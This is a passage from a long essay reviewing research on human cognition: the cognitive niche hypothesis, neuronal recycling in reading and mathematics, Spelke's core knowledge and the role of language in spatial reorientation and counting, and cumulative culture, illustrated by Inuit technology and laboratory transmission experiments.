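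Genes offer another test, because Pinker predicts that those with a special effect on intelligence, language or social life will show signs of past selection. His leading example in 2010 was FOXP2. People with a damaged copy have trouble with speech and grammar, and the human version differs from the great ape version in two places. Geneticists had taken the pattern of variation in the gene as evidence of selection in the human lineage. But in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined genomes from a wider range of populations and found no evidence of recent selection on the gene. Neanderthals had the same two changes, so any selection for them probably came much earlier.

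Another of Pinker's examples, the gene ASPM, is weak for a different reason. Mutations in it can cause an abnormally small brain and low intelligence, and it shows signs of selection since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. But selection on a gene that affects brain size cannot distinguish Pinker's theory, as he wants to, from the view that evolution changed only general properties of the brain, such as its size. Genetic evidence of selection for language or social skill would not single out his theory either, because theories that emphasise learning from others also predict such selection.

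Some claims of the cognitive niche account can be tested, so it is more than a just-so story, but the evidence so far fits several rival accounts equally well. That evidence also bears almost entirely on why people became good at practical reasoning. Better fossil or genomic evidence could confirm that part of the account without showing how practical reasoning led to mathematics.

### Metaphor and mathematics

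Metaphor can explain mathematics only if it works in thought as well as in words. Some patients with severe aphasia can still do mathematics, and they are not relying on phrases such as "goes to" or "approaches". This is compatible with Pinker's view that such phrases merely reveal connections between concepts. Brain scans can test whether arithmetic uses the brain's systems for processing space.

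Some mathematical ideas seem to grow out of concrete ones. According to Pinker, children extend their sense of number by noticing the similarity between an amount getting larger, a position further along a line, and a word that comes later in the counting sequence. They can then use the line to reason about numbers as well as name them. For example, four steps followed by three steps end in the same place as three followed by four, so 4 + 3 = 3 + 4.

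But people cannot tell from a metaphor alone which of its inferences are safe. They speak of giving someone an idea as they speak of giving someone a fish, but they don't conclude that the giver no longer has the idea, because they already know how ideas work. Nobody yet has that kind of knowledge about a new branch of mathematics.

Two ways of comparing amounts, both drawn from everyday experience with objects, give opposite answers to the question of whether there are more whole numbers than even numbers. A box that holds everything in a smaller box and other things besides holds more, and the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, so there should be more whole numbers. But people who match cups with saucers and have none left over conclude that there are equally many of each, and every whole number n can be matched with the even number 2n (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6) with no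 even number left over.

In set theory, mathematicians define two collections as equal in size if their members can be paired one to one. By that definition there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, which still strikes most people as odd. Metaphor can explain where both this idea of size and the intuitive one came from. But people need some further ability to choose between them and to keep following the chosen definition when it conflicts with intuition. The general reasoning systems in the frontal lobes are one candidate. The closest equivalent in a forager's life may have been the discipline of working out what would follow if a guess about an animal were true, and then going to check.

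## Which older brain circuits do reading and arithmetic use?

Reading is easier than higher mathematics to trace to older parts of the brain, because researchers can scan children before and after they learn to read. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, and most could not read until the last few hundred years. That is too little time for natural selection to have produced a circuit for reading. Yet in nearly all readers, a small patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, responds more strongly to written words than to other images. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area.

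Damage to this area makes reading difficult. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) recounts the neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine's report from the 1890s of a patient who could still write but had to read letter by letter. Nobody is born with a module for reading, even though such a selective problem would normally count as evidence for one. A specialised mechanism in an adult brain therefore doesn't prove that natural selection shaped it for its present use. For example, R.M.'s trouble with spotting cheats suggests that this ability has some machinery of its own, but not that the machinery evolved to catch cheats.

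### The recycling hypothesis

In 2007 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that people learn cultural inventions such as reading by repurposing older brain circuits, a process they called neuronal recycling. *A cultural side effect* quotes them as saying that these circuits must be "sufficiently close to the required function" and flexible enough to change with learning. To read, people must recognise small shapes of varying size at the centre of their gaze and connect them with sounds and meanings. The visual cortex already recognises objects at different sizes and distances, and some parts of it both receive detailed information from the centre of gaze and connect well to language areas.

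Three predictions follow. If the most suitable circuits are in roughly the same place in everyone, people should process written words there whatever script they learn. Reading should be easy to learn where it relies on what the circuit already does and hard where it conflicts with that function. And if the circuit has limited capacity, using it for words may make it worse at its original function.

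### Why words end up in the same place

The evidence mostly supports the first prediction. *A universal reading network* reports brain scans of French and Chinese children, whose scripts look very different. The children's strongest responses were about 48 millimetres from the midline of the brain for words, 39 for faces and 30 for houses. Scripts do make some difference. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* (Park and Fine, 2024) describes a study in which people who read both English and French used almost exactly the same patches of the brain for the two languages. People who read English and Chinese had additional patches for Chinese, in regions that also respond strongly to faces. One possible reason is that recognising a Chinese character, like recognising a face, depends on the overall arrangement of its parts.

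The word area also responds to Braille in people who have been blind from an early age, so the visual demands of reading cannot fully explain its location. Hannagan, Amedi and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of the specialization for letters and numbers in ventral occipitotemporal cortex*, suggest that the area's connections determine where it is. This would also explain why people whose language areas are mainly in the right hemisphere tend to have their word area there too. Ghuman and colleagues cite studies that found this part of the visual cortex already connected to language networks in infants and in children who cannot yet read. Reading could not have produced connections that existed before it, so this is strong evidence for an older constraint on the area's location.

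Evidence about ease of learning is thinner but also supports the hypothesis. In one experiment, adults who learned a new script with human faces as letters did so less efficiently than adults whose script used Korean letters. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* cites monkeys never trained on letters as evidence that primate vision already provides much of what is needed to recognise letter strings.

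A circuit's older function can also interfere with its new use. The visual system benefits from treating mirror images as equivalent, because a cup is the same cup whether its handle points left or right. But a child who does this with letters will confuse "b" and "d". Readers have to learn to notice the difference, and *A cultural side effect* reports that learning to read then interferes with recognising familiar objects. The interference is probably narrow. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* reports that a large study of children learning to read English found no effect on general tests of visual skill.

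### Do words displace faces?

Learning to read would do more harm if it took over cortex that people would otherwise use to recognise faces. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), compared adults who could and could not read. Better readers showed a slightly weaker response to faces at the word area's usual site in the left hemisphere, and a much stronger response in the right hemisphere.

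This looks like displacement, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Adults who never learned to read usually differ from readers in other ways, including how long they spent at school. Researchers also averaged the scans of many people, which can make neighbouring areas appear to overlap because one person's face area may lie where another person's word area does.

Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, made a similar comparison and found that learning to read had not reduced the areas that responded to faces, houses or tools. They scanned more than ninety adults in northern India, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019). Brain activity for letters and for faces was more alike in readers than in people who could not read, so the two kinds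 of image seem to share some cortex.

Following the same children over time avoids some of these problems. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten French six-year-olds six times between the end of kindergarten and the end of their first year of school, and eight of them again a year later. The children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and headless bodies while watching for the cartoon character Waldo, a task that required no reading. At first none could read more than seven words a minute. They averaged 33 by the end of the first school year and 59 a year later. A response specific to words appeared within two to four months of starting school, already in the usual adult location.

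The researchers then checked the earlier scans to see what the future word area had responded to. Over the first five sessions it responded most to tools (0.51 on their scale), followed by bodies (0.32), houses (0.11) and faces (0.09). It had never been part of the face area. As the children learned to read, their responses to faces, houses, bodies and tools did not measurably shrink or move, and the new word area went on responding to tools as before.

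Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues revised the hypothesis to fit the children's scans. They proposed that words take up patches of cortex that have not yet specialised when school begins. If a child never learns to read, responses to faces and tools gradually spread into those patches instead. On this account, the left hemisphere responds less to faces in literate adults because learning to read stopped the face area from growing there, not because the area had shrunk. This reconciles the scans with the 2010 results, but it makes "recycling" a less apt name, since unspecialised patches have little to recycle. Scans of ten children over two years are also too few, and cover too short a time, to show whether reading blocks later growth.

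Other research suggests that responses to words can displace responses to limbs, though not to faces. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (Blauch, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) describes a second long-term study of children, in which brain areas that had responded weakly to limbs came to respond to words. Their response to limbs faded as the children grew older. The French study could not have detected this, because it used whole bodies without heads and had no separate category for limbs.

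An experiment can separate the effects of learning to read from those of growing older. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned five-year-olds to one of two 30-hour summer courses, each lasting two weeks. One course taught letters and their sounds, while the other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening comprehension without any text. Before and after the course, the researchers measured the magnetic fields produced by the children's brain activity as they looked at words, faces and cars.

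The response to words compared with cars changed differently in the two groups, mainly because it weakened among the children who had not studied letters, which the hypothesis does not predict. If words were displacing other images, the children whose response to words grew most should also have had the largest drop in their response to faces or cars. In the group that learned letters, however, changes in the response to words correlated positively with changes in the response to faces (0.48) and cars (0.40). These correlations don't rule out displacement, because a child who paid more attention the second time might respond more strongly to everything. The course was also too short to produce a response specific to words, so displacement could still happen later.

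Words and faces may compete for visual cortex when space is scarce. Yeatman and colleagues cite a study of people who had lost visual cortex in the right hemisphere to surgery. In these people, words and faces seemed to compete for space in the left hemisphere, whereas in a healthy brain the face area can expand in the right.

### Sharing cortex and connecting vision to language

According to the theory of graded hemispheric specialisation, competition is a matter of degree. Recognising words and recognising faces both need fine detail from the centre of gaze, so they compete for the same parts of the cortex in both hemispheres. Words have the advantage in the left hemisphere, where they can be processed close to the language areas, and this pushes faces towards the right. If the theory is correct, the more a person's brain responses to words favour the left hemisphere, the more their responses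 to faces should favour the right.

Blauch and colleagues did not find this pattern when they measured responses to words and faces against the response to objects. When they measured them against a period of looking at a fixed point, the two responses tended to lean towards the same side of the brain. In a much larger set of scans, responses to faces tended to lean towards the opposite side from responses to tools and the same side as responses to bodies. They also leaned further right in people whose language leaned further left. Blauch and colleagues suggest that language competes with social understanding in the temporal lobe, and that face recognition shifts to the right along with social understanding. These results are evidence against a special competition between words and faces, but they support the broader idea that visual abilities share cortex in varying proportions.

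Ghuman and colleagues place more weight on connections than on visual processing. They argue that the word area lies where two older routes from vision to language diverge. One connects the shapes of a speaker's mouth with sounds, which helps people lip-read. Mouth shapes and letters both correspond to sounds systematically, so the same route lets readers pronounce an invented word such as "lerm". The other connects objects with their names. Nothing about the shape of a cup suggests the word "cup", and readers need a similarly arbitrary connection for "yacht" because its spelling is a poor guide to its pronunciation. After brain damage, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, while others can sound out words but pronounce "yacht" as "ya-ch-t".

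A stronger form of this view holds that the area is a general interface between vision and language and does not represent written words in particular. Recordings from electrodes inside the brain make this less likely, because they show that activity in the area reflects combinations of letters in the first quarter of a second after a word appears, and then distinguishes between words with similar spellings. The weaker form is compatible with recycling, because a new skill can reuse existing connections. Braille readers show that connections matter even without vision, and the trouble with mirror-image letters shows that old visual habits matter too.

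### From number to advanced mathematics

The intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe on each side of the brain, is the leading candidate for an older circuit that arithmetic uses. According to *The brain-structural correlates of mathematical expertise*, researchers report it as active more often than any other region during basic number tasks, whether or not the tasks use written numerals. All primates may have inherited a system there for estimating number and other quantities, and human infants also have a rough sense of number. According to the recycling hypothesis, exact arithmetic builds on this system.

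But arithmetic uses more than one circuit. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a study of 28 adults doing mental arithmetic. When they remembered an answer, the most active region was the angular gyrus, further back in the parietal lobe. When they had to calculate, they used a wider network of frontal and parietal regions.

People might remember sums such as 2 + 3 = 5 as phrases, which would require some of the brain circuits used for speech. Alvarez-Rivero, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Crossroads in the Learning Brain*, tested this by scanning the brains of 34 mothers and 41 children as they checked single-digit additions and judged whether written words rhymed. Brain activity during the two tasks overlapped, mainly in the left frontal lobe. The researchers had expected activity during small sums to resemble activity during rhyming most, because people usually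 know those answers by heart, but larger sums resembled it more. Remembered phrases may therefore not explain the overlap.

In *Separate lanes for adding and reading in the white matter highways*, 20 adults saw symbols that blended numbers with letters. They added the symbols, read them as words or remembered their colours. Adding and reading relied on different but neighbouring brain regions, even though the symbols were the same and the tasks made similar demands on memory and inner speech.

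Higher mathematics is a harder test, because a mathematician working on topology may not be thinking about numbers. Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene (2016) scanned professional mathematicians, and equally educated people from other fields, as they judged whether spoken statements about advanced mathematics or general knowledge were true. In the mathematicians, the mathematical statements activated parietal, frontal and lower temporal regions that also respond to simple numbers, but caused little activity in areas that process language. This was true for geometry and topology as well as algebra. The mathematicians also had weaker responses to faces near some of these regions, though a comparison between professions cannot show that mathematics was the cause.

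Two studies from 2026 found a similar division in people with less training. In *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain*, sentences about mathematics activated the intraparietal sulcus and related areas, while other sentences activated a separate network for meaning. *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network* reports much the same pattern in children aged five to eight. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how long each child took to answer, so it does not simply reflect the difficulty of the mathematical questions.

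These experiments show that understanding a mathematical statement involves more than understanding its words. They are weaker evidence that mathematics develops from a sense of quantity, because many of the same frontal and parietal regions belong to the multiple-demand network, which is active during hard tasks of many kinds. They also do not confirm Pinker's proposal that people reason about abstract subjects by using ideas about space, because one region could handle both distance and number even if people don't use either one to understand the other.

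### How much the old circuits decide

The recycling hypothesis applies to every new skill, but it still rules out wide variation between people and cultures in which brain areas a skill uses and how those areas work. A reviewer of *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception*, a paper about how people read graphs, objected that some inventions should not depend on recycling. The reply in the paper is that every invention has to use brain areas that evolved for something else.

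There is good evidence that older brain circuits constrain how people learn to read. Children can learn scripts that none of their ancestors saw, but where the brain comes to recognize written words depends on connections that existed before they learned to read, and older visual habits make some letters hard to tell apart. These constraints may also have shaped the scripts themselves. In ancient Egypt, writing moved from the pictures of hieroglyphs to the abstract strokes of demotic, and Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues suggest that abstract shapes are easier to learn because they do not overlap with categories such as faces and tools. Researchers have located brain activity involved in mathematics, but they have not explained how a system for estimating quantities could come to support exact numbers, let alone topology.

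## Does language join separate kinds of early knowledge?

In *What Babies Know* (2022), the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke traces human knowledge to a few systems present in infancy, including one for estimating quantities. Each system handles only its own subject, and Spelke thinks children get beyond these limits largely by learning a language. Psychologists have tested this idea mainly by studying how people find a hidden toy after losing their bearings and how children learn to count.

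### Core knowledge

Spelke calls the knowledge these systems provide "core knowledge". She proposes six systems, which deal with objects, places, number, agents, social beings, and the forms of things such as plants. The object system represents only what solid bodies have in common, which is that they hold together, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other. It therefore applies equally to a car and a grape.

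Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) describes core systems as appearing early in infancy, working in much the same way in adults and other animals, and running automatically and unconsciously, unaffected by what the person believes (encapsulation). Fodor's modules have several of these features, including encapsulation. But core systems also represent things nobody can perceive directly, such as the direction of a place that is out of sight.

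Most of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things, since they tend to look longer at something new or unexpected. In one experiment, four-month-olds watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests they had taken the moving rod to be one object. When the rod had stayed still behind the block, infants looked equally long at both.

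The object system seems to follow things by their movements and ignore what kind of thing they are. Ten-month-olds saw a toy duck appear at one side of a screen and a shoe at the other, never both at once. When the screen came down, they were no more surprised to see one object than two, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. Infants of about nine months did expect two objects if an adult said "Look, a truck" for one and "Look, a duck" for the other, but not if the adult said "Look, a toy" both times. Spelke takes this as an early sign that language helps infants go beyond core knowledge.

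Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling these systems innate does not explain how they develop. Newly hatched chicks pass some of the same tests as infants. This is good evidence that the object system needs little experience, but it does not explain how the system forms. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, accept innate concepts but think six systems are too few.

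Other critics dispute the timing. Spelke thinks infants under ten months see a movement as either a goal-directed action or a social gesture, but not both, because the systems for agents and social beings compete for attention. The psychologist Kiley Hamlin argues in *Core morality?* (2023) that younger infants already understand social goals. If so, infants combine two core systems before they know many words. Waxman reports in *Developmental origin of a language–cognition interface in infants* (2024) that language and core knowledge are already linked at three months, so language might still contribute to such early combinations.

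One of the best-known findings about social goals did not replicate in a large study. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. The ManyBabies consortium repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and reported in 2025 that 49% of infants chose the helper, no different from chance. This weakens the case for early social understanding more than Spelke's theory, since she had already suggested that infants might reach for the helper out of curiosity. But few experiments on objects and number have been repeated on this scale. Spelke acknowledges that some findings about continuous motion do not always replicate with filmed events, and suggests this is because infants are used to seeing things vanish on screens.

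### A toy in a corner

If a toy is hidden in a rectangular room, in a corner with a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, the diagonally opposite corner fits the same description. Someone who has been spun around with their eyes shut can use the room's shape to narrow the search to these two corners, but needs something else, such as a blue wall, to choose between them.

In 1986 Ken Cheng found that disoriented rats looking for food searched the two geometrically correct corners equally, despite obvious differences in brightness, pattern and smell. Hermer and Spelke (1996) found the same behaviour in children aged 18 to 24 months, who ignored a bright blue wall. The children could use such landmarks when they were not disoriented, so they had not simply failed to notice them. Children can also detect small differences in a room's shape. In *Spontaneous Reorientation Is Guided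 by Perceived Surface Distance*, three-year-olds searched the geometrically correct corners 66% of the time, where chance was 50%, in a room whose sides differed by only 11%.

Adults go straight to the correct corner. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, suggest that they do it with phrases such as "left of the blue wall". A child can learn "left" from the system that represents the room's shape and "blue" from the one that represents colour, and grammar then lets the words combine, whatever they refer to. This answers Fodor's objection that nobody can learn a phrase without already being able to think what it means, because the child needs only the separate ideas beforehand. At about six, children begin to succeed when the toy is to the left or right of the coloured wall. Success at that age correlated with using "left" and "right"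 in speech, but not with vocabulary size, non-verbal IQ or understanding of spatial words.

Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tested whether adults rely on language while working out where an object is hidden. Sixteen students watched an experimenter hide some keys, turned around at least ten times with their eyes closed, and then pointed to a corner. They usually chose the correct corner when they were silent, but when they repeated a recording of newspaper articles word by word throughout the task, they divided their choices between that corner and the opposite one, as toddlers do. Students who clapped along to a changing rhythm instead of repeating speech also did worse than usual, but still favoured the correct corner.

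Two further experiments suggest that repeating speech interfered with combining the cues rather than noticing them. When an experimenter hid an object directly behind a coloured wall, 11 of 12 students who were repeating speech later picked the right wall. When a toy was to one side of a wall, another 16 students remembered the side but chose the wrong colour as often as the right one.

The comparison with clapping is informative only if clapping was at least as hard as repeating speech. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues checked this by having people search for a letter on a screen while either clapping or repeating speech, but only five people did each version, too few to establish whether clapping was as hard.

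### Combining cues without words

Animals without language can sometimes use both cues. *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms* (Ratliff and Newcombe, 2005) lists experiments in which chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys did so. It also describes a study in which children aged 17 to 24 months used the coloured wall when the room had four times the floor area. Those children were years away from talking about left and right, so the result is a serious problem for the claim that combining the cues requires language.

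Defenders of the claim reply that animals usually get a lot of training and may learn a simpler trick. Cheng's rats eventually learned to choose the correct corner when each corner had its own panel. But when he removed the panels from the correct corner and the one opposite, they went back to choosing equally between those two. They had probably learned which panel was next to the food rather than how the panels fitted into the room. This reply does not explain the results from the toddlers in the larger room, who had no such training.

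Duval (2024), in *In defense of language-independent flexibility*, points to recordings from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. After a rodent loses its bearings, these cells can realign with the shape of its enclosure, and also with a coloured card on the wall if the animal has had time to learn that the card stays put. Duval infers that a single mechanism receives both kinds of information without help from language. Spelke suggests that the card may look like a raised surface, and so count as part of the room's shape. Duval answers that the animals should then use the card whether or not it had stayed put before. The recordings show that rodents have the means to combine the cues, but the animals don't always do so. In one of the studies Duval cites, mice searched the wrong corner almost as often as the right one despite a distinctive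 marking on a wall. Carruthers, who once used the reorientation experiments to argue that language joins the outputs of modules, has since rejected that argument.

Repeating speech also does not always disrupt performance. In the original procedure, students were told only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. With those instructions, Ratliff and Newcombe's participants chose the correct corner on about 67% of trials while repeating speech, compared with 83% when silent. Using only the room's shape would have given them 50%. Participants who were told what the task was and had a practice trial scored 87% while repeating speech and 93% when silent, a difference that could easily be chance. People did worst when their second task was to picture a block letter and classify its corners. Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues (2007), in *Spatial reorientation*, similarly found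 that a spatial task disrupted people in a large square room, while repeating speech did not.

*Linguistic Processes in Visuospatial Representation* (Bek, Blades and colleagues, 2009) compared repeating prose with repeating meaningless syllables. If grammar joins the cues, repeating prose should impair performance more, because it occupies grammar as well as the voice, but people did slightly better with prose. They also beat the 25% expected from random guessing in both conditions, though this is weaker evidence because using only the shape of the room would make them right half the time. In the later *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, repeating prose disrupted people only when the instructions were unclear and there were irrelevant things in view.

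### Signers in Nicaragua

The best evidence that language helps comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, after schools brought them together. The first group learned it while it was still rudimentary. Children who arrived about ten years later learned a richer version at the same age. In a study published in 2010, Jennie Pyers and colleagues, including Spelke, tested both groups as adults. The second group signed left and right more consistently and was better at finding a hidden object in a room with one coloured wall.

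Signers who marked left and right more consistently did better when disoriented, while a different feature of their spatial signing predicted success on a task with a rotated box. General ability or education would not obviously produce such a specific pattern, though the groups may have differed in schooling or in other ways. Learning to talk about left and right probably makes people more likely to notice and remember such relations, even if toddlers and fish can sometimes use them without words.

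### From estimating to counting

The case for language is stronger with number. Infants have two ways of representing quantity, neither of which is counting. One, the approximate number system, estimates the size of a set. Newborns who heard a series of syllables looked longer at a picture with a matching number of objects when the numbers were 4 and 12, but not when they were 4 and 8. By six months, infants could tell apart numbers in a two-to-one ratio.

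Psychologists often model a person's estimate of n things as a bell curve centred on n, with a standard deviation of wn, where w measures the person's imprecision. The chance of correctly judging which of two sets is larger is then Φ(|n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²))), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the sets and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If w is 0.15, a plausible value for an adult, someone comparing 10 dots with 20 will almost always be right. They will be right 67% of the time with 10 and 11, and equally often with 20 and 22, because only the ratio matters. With 50 and 51, the figure falls to 54%. So this estimation system cannot supply the idea that every number has a next one exactly one larger.

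The object system can register the addition of one thing, but only up to about three things. In experiments by Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Marc Hauser, infants watched an adult put crackers into two buckets. They went to the bucket with more when the choice was 1 versus 2 or 2 versus 3, but chose at random between 2 and 4, although the ratio is the same as for 1 and 2. Adults keep both systems. Their brain responses grow as the number of dots rises from one to three, which suggests that they attend to each dot. From 8 to 24 dots, these responses stay level, and the brain responds instead to changes in the number.

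In Carey's account, children start towards exact number with a list of words they can recite but don't understand. A two-year-old may say "one, two, three, four" but hand over a handful of toys when asked for two. Over many months, children learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three", by linking each word to a small set they can hold in mind. Then they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and they extend the pattern to the rest of the list. Spelke argues that number words join the two early systems. The object system contributes the idea of adding one individual, and the approximate system contributes the idea of a set with a size. Carey gives the approximate system only a small role in the first step.

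Lance Rips and colleagues object that the first three numbers do not determine how the list continues. Hours on a clock also go up by one, but they return to one after twelve. A child who concludes that numbers never start again must already have some idea of how numbers work. The leap may also be less sudden than Carey supposed. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found in 2012 that many children who could count out a set correctly did not know which number word applied after someone added one more object. Children seem to learn counting as a procedure first and understand it later.

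If people need a counting list to represent exact numbers, adults without one should have only the two early systems. The Mundurukú of the Amazon have number words up to about five and do not use the larger of these words exactly. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues reported that Mundurukú speakers could compare and add large sets of dots approximately, about as well as French adults. But they had trouble with exact subtractions such as 6 − 4, even though the answer was small enough for them to name.

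Peter Gordon reported similar limits the same year among the Pirahã, another Amazonian people. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2008 that the Pirahã have no word for any exact number, even one. Pirahã adults could lay out balloons to match a visible row of spools of thread, but they made errors when they had to remember the number. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found errors even when the row was visible, so it is unclear how well people can match exact quantities without number words.

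These peoples differ from schooled adults in much more than vocabulary, and they have little need to count large sets. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues separated some of these influences by studying deaf Nicaraguans who had never learned a sign language but had jobs, used money and held up fingers to show quantities. For quantities above three, the participants often held up only approximately the right number of fingers. Apparently, living among people who count did not enable them to show larger numbers reliably without learning a counting routine.

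### Learning with words and thinking without them

People with severe aphasia can still reason and do mathematics, which counts against the view that adults must combine ideas in words. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues predicted that people with language impairments would search a room more like toddlers. But in 2010, Bek and colleagues found that people with severe aphasia could still combine the room's shape with a landmark, so adults do not need working language for this task. The results from toddlers in the larger room suggest that people don't need spatial language to acquire the ability either.

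The difference between needing language to learn and needing it to think is clearer with number. Some patients with aphasia can still do sums, but they learned to count before their injuries. Once people have learned exact number, they often go on using words, but they have alternatives. In *Language and number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) taught sums to Russian–English bilinguals, who then recalled exact answers better in the language they had learned them in, but approximate answers equally well in both. Frank and colleagues (2012) found that English speakers made errors like those of the Pirahã when they had to remember quantities while repeating speech. But written digits can replace spoken numbers, and with practice people can calculate by picturing the beads of an abacus.

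The Pirahã also show that having a language is not enough to give people exact large numbers. They can combine words for different subjects in a sentence, as everyone can, but they lack a list of number words and a routine for matching it to things. Someone had to invent the list and the routine, and each child has to learn them from other people.

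## How much of human competence comes from culture?

Counting is one of many skills that people learn from others and could hardly invent alone. Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for skills and knowledge that people improve over generations beyond what one person could invent. Some anthropologists think cumulative culture explains most of what Pinker attributes to individual reasoning about cause and effect.

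In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but they argue that no one is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. In their view, people spread to almost every habitat on land because they learned from each other.

### Surviving in the Arctic

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in northern Canada, where average winter temperatures are between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit there made their best clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They had no trees for fuel, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find one of its breathing holes under the snow, tether a bit of down over the opening and wait motionless, sometimes for hours, until the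 down moved.

Hunting caribou required a powerful bow. People elsewhere often made one from a long piece of dense, springy wood, but the Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler. Bending a bow squeezes the side facing the archer and stretches the far side. The Inuit's materials withstand squeezing better than stretching, so they lashed a web of sinew, which is strong when stretched, to the far side. Other peoples glued the sinew on, but the Inuit probably had no glue that would hold in the cold and damp.

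In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out from Britain with two ships and food for three years to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short the men tried to escape on foot, and all of them died. Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and then completed the first voyage through the passage.

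Comparing Franklin's men with Amundsen's is not quite fair, because Franklin's expedition had more than a hundred men to feed, many of them with scurvy, while Amundsen had a crew of six. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group remembered the lost tools but could not recreate them, so for about forty years they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their well-stocked streams. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew.

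This is good evidence that intelligence and a strong motive may not be enough to reinvent a tool, even one that people know is possible. The group was small, however, and a larger one might have recovered the tools sooner.

### Why copying alone is not enough

Boyd and colleagues point out that copying would not make a population any better at surviving if all it did was let copiers benefit from a discovery without doing the work.

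Suppose that knowing the right way to find food is worth 10 units and that working it out uses up 3 of them, leaving 7. In one generation out of ten, conditions change and the old way becomes worthless. While copiers are rare, each has a 90% chance of picking up a method that still works, so they average 9 units and copying spreads. But as it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose methods may be several generations out of date. Once about 74% of the population copies, only 70% of copiers have a method that works, so they average 7 units, the same as people who work it out themselves. Copying then stops spreading, and people are no better off than if nobody had copied.

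Copying helps the whole population only if it improves what there is to copy. People can make such improvements by trusting their own observations when the evidence is clear and copying when it is not. They can also start from a good design and adjust it. About half of all small random changes to a bow will improve it, unless it is already the best possible, but large changes seldom do. Improving a decent bow is therefore much easier than designing one from nothing.

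People can also copy whoever is most successful. A boy whose uncle's bow shoots farther than his own may copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, although only the plaiting makes it shoot farther. Later he may add a feature from the best bow in a neighbouring community. His new bow could be better than any earlier one, even if nobody knows why.

Cumulative culture works much like natural selection. People make things in different ways, others copy the versions that seem to work, and each generation starts from the improved versions.

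Boyd and colleagues describe people who benefit from customs they do not understand. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating several kinds of sea creature that can contain dangerous toxins. The women share these taboos but explain them in quite different ways, and they seem to learn them from prestigious women. Children also copy adults faithfully, repeating even the unnecessary steps an adult uses to open a puzzle box, while chimpanzees mostly skip those steps.

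Other inventions owe more to reasoning. Hunters in West Greenland could not shoot from kayaks, because the boats veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, then fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him, but they were ashamed of their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to keep the kayaks steady. Hunters spent the next fifty years refining them into the modern keel. The crucial step of putting the plate fully underwater was an accident, but Reimer was trying things that might solve a problem he had identified, not changing his kayak at random.

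### The wheel experiment

Historical cases rarely reveal how much the inventors understood. Psychologists can study this in a laboratory with chains of people, each starting from what the last one achieved. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes how Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen used this method with paper planes and spaghetti towers. People later in the chains made planes that flew farther and towers that were taller, although everyone had the same amount of time.

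In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, used an unfamiliar device, a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long, so they could also test what people understood. Each of the wheel's four spokes held a weight that could be set at any of 12 distances from the axle, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

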